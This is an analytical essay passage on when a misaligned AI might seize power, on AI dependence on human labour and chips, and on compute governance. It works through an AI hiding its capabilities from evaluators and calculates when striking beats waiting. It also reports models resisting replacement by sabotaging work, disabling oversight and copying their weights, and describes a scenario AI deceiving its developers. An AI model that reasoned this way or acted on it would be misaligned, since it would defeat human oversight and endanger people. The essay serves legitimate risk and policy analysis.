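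Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the AI Futures Project, said in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (80,000 Hours, 2025) that human workers in this period would be "moist robots". As with the AI guidance Forethought describes, the AI would stop needing workers' expertise before it stopped needing their labour, so engineers might lose their bargaining power years before technicians did.

People could try to stop the process while the AI still needed them. Mohseni shows that a side whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, so the other side may prefer to stop the process even if both could gain from continuing. But people have to know when to act. If they would stop any highly capable AI, every such AI has a reason to appear less capable, including one that means well. Suppose continuing is worth 100 units to the AI and evaluators have a 40% chance of catching the pretence.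 In Mohseni's model, the AI is better off pretending if doing so reduces its payoff by less than 60 units.

### Reasons to act early

Waiting is also risky for the AI, because people might discover or replace it first. Suppose it has a 60% chance of seizing power now and would have a 95% chance in three years. If the risk of being discovered or replaced is 10% each year, waiting raises its chance of success to about 69% (0.95 × 0.9³). If the risk is 20% each year, waiting lowers its chance to about 49%, so it would be more likely to succeed by acting now.

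Developers replace their models often. An AI that expects a successor within six months can't wait ten years for robots unless it can influence the successor's goals. In AI 2027, Agent-4 does this, but it is a difficult technical problem, and an AI that couldn't solve it might have to act soon or not at all. OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 after finding signs of deception, and a committee votes 6–4 to keep it running. If Agent-4 had expected to lose that vote, it would have had much less reason to be patient.

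Some evidence suggests that current models resist replacement. Salib and Goldstein cite two studies in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models made subtle mistakes on purpose, tried to disable their oversight, or tried to copy what they believed were their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. The researchers had designed the situations to see whether this could happen, so the results don't show how often it would happen in normal use. But the models that resisted did so even though they depended on people for everything.

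Competition from rivals could also lead an AI to act sooner. In AI 2027, the Chinese company DeepCent is only a few months behind OpenBrain. An AI in OpenBrain's position might fear that a rival with other goals would seize power first. In the scenario, the two AIs avoid this danger by striking a bargain, which they can verify because they know how to build a successor that will keep to it. Without that ability, each might attack early because it expected the other to.

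An AI might also have goals that don't require it to survive. If it wanted above all to end suffering, for example, it might kill everyone and accept that its own hardware would soon fail. AI 2027 describes a milder version of this, in which individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down and only the collective tries to preserve itself.

Finally, an AI could be wrong about what it needs. It might have read every chipmaking manual and still not know that some machine works only because a technician taps a sticking valve every morning. Human experts disagree by orders of magnitude about how many people a highly automated AI economy would still need, and an AI that couldn't test its plans openly might not estimate this any better. Like the silicon shield, the restraint depends on what a potential attacker believes. An AI might underestimate its dependence and destroy both humanity and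 itself, or overestimate it and wait longer than necessary.

### Chip production as a means of control

Governments can use an AI's dependence on chips before any AI tries to seize power. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they decide they should. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued for halting work on the most advanced AI, but much of his analysis would also apply to a government that only wanted to slow or steer that work.

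In the system he considers, governments would ban training runs above a certain amount of computation. They would gather large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track every new chip, restrict research that made the limits easier to evade, and inspect one another's compliance. This is practical partly because chip production is concentrated. Inspectors could watch new chips leave the factory much more easily than they could find chips already sold around the world.

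The control works much better on training than on a finished model. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, someone may have copied it, and no government can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains such a model.

He lists 15 ways governments could lose this control and classes five as almost impossible to reverse. One is progress in algorithms, which he cites estimates of as cutting the computation needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 GPUs to train today, ten GPUs could train it in the same time after about eight years at the lower rate, or a little over two years at the higher rate. Control over fabs would then matter much less, because the chips people already owned would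 be enough.

Barnett also worries that chip production could spread to more countries, which he thinks would be hard to reverse. He advises governments to keep the supply chain concentrated and to allow chipmaking equipment only into countries likely to accept inspections. This advice conflicts with Pham and Scholten's aim of spreading new fabs among allies, and concentrating production in Taiwan leaves the whole supply chain exposed to a war. Barnett himself says that a war between the United States and China could prevent any agreement on AI. A small number of fabs in several cooperative countries might be the best compromise. Export controls also push China to make its own chipmaking machines, which could leave it with a supply chain that foreign inspectors can't see.

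### Keeping people necessary

If dependence makes AI safer, governments could try to preserve it. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still requires people, as well as how capable AI has become. He also wants people to keep the ability to penalise an AI, for example by cutting its power. And he wants them to make commitments that bind later systems, and to do so while humans can still halt the transition.

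A law could require people to do certain jobs in fabs or power plants. This would cost little at first, while fabs still need technicians anyway. But if robots capable of doing those jobs were already available, the law would create very little real dependence, because an AI that had seized power could ignore it and use the robots. Limiting the number of such robots would protect people better, because the AI would have to build more before it could do without human workers.

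Such a limit would have much greater drawbacks. People would have to go on doing dangerous and unpleasant work, countries with ageing populations would lose possible carers, and new factories would take longer to build. The limit might be enforceable at first, while the precision gears that humanoid robots need are still scarce.

Companies and governments mostly have incentives to automate. A company that automates can expand faster than one that waits for trained staff, and a country with millions of robots could outproduce its rivals in a war. In AI 2027, American commanders are uneasy about removing people from military decisions, but they do it once they believe China has dangerous new weapons. If only one country kept people necessary, it would give up these advantages without preventing an AI elsewhere from becoming independent of humans. Governments would therefore need an agreement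 they could verify, as they would for Barnett's limits on training.

Even a successful agreement might not protect everyone equally. If the AI still needed humans only for chips and a few kinds of repair, the people who controlled those would have the leverage. In one of Mohseni's examples, a small elite controls computing and its supply chain, and stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is almost independent. Everyone else has to rely much sooner on the goodwill of the AI or the elite.
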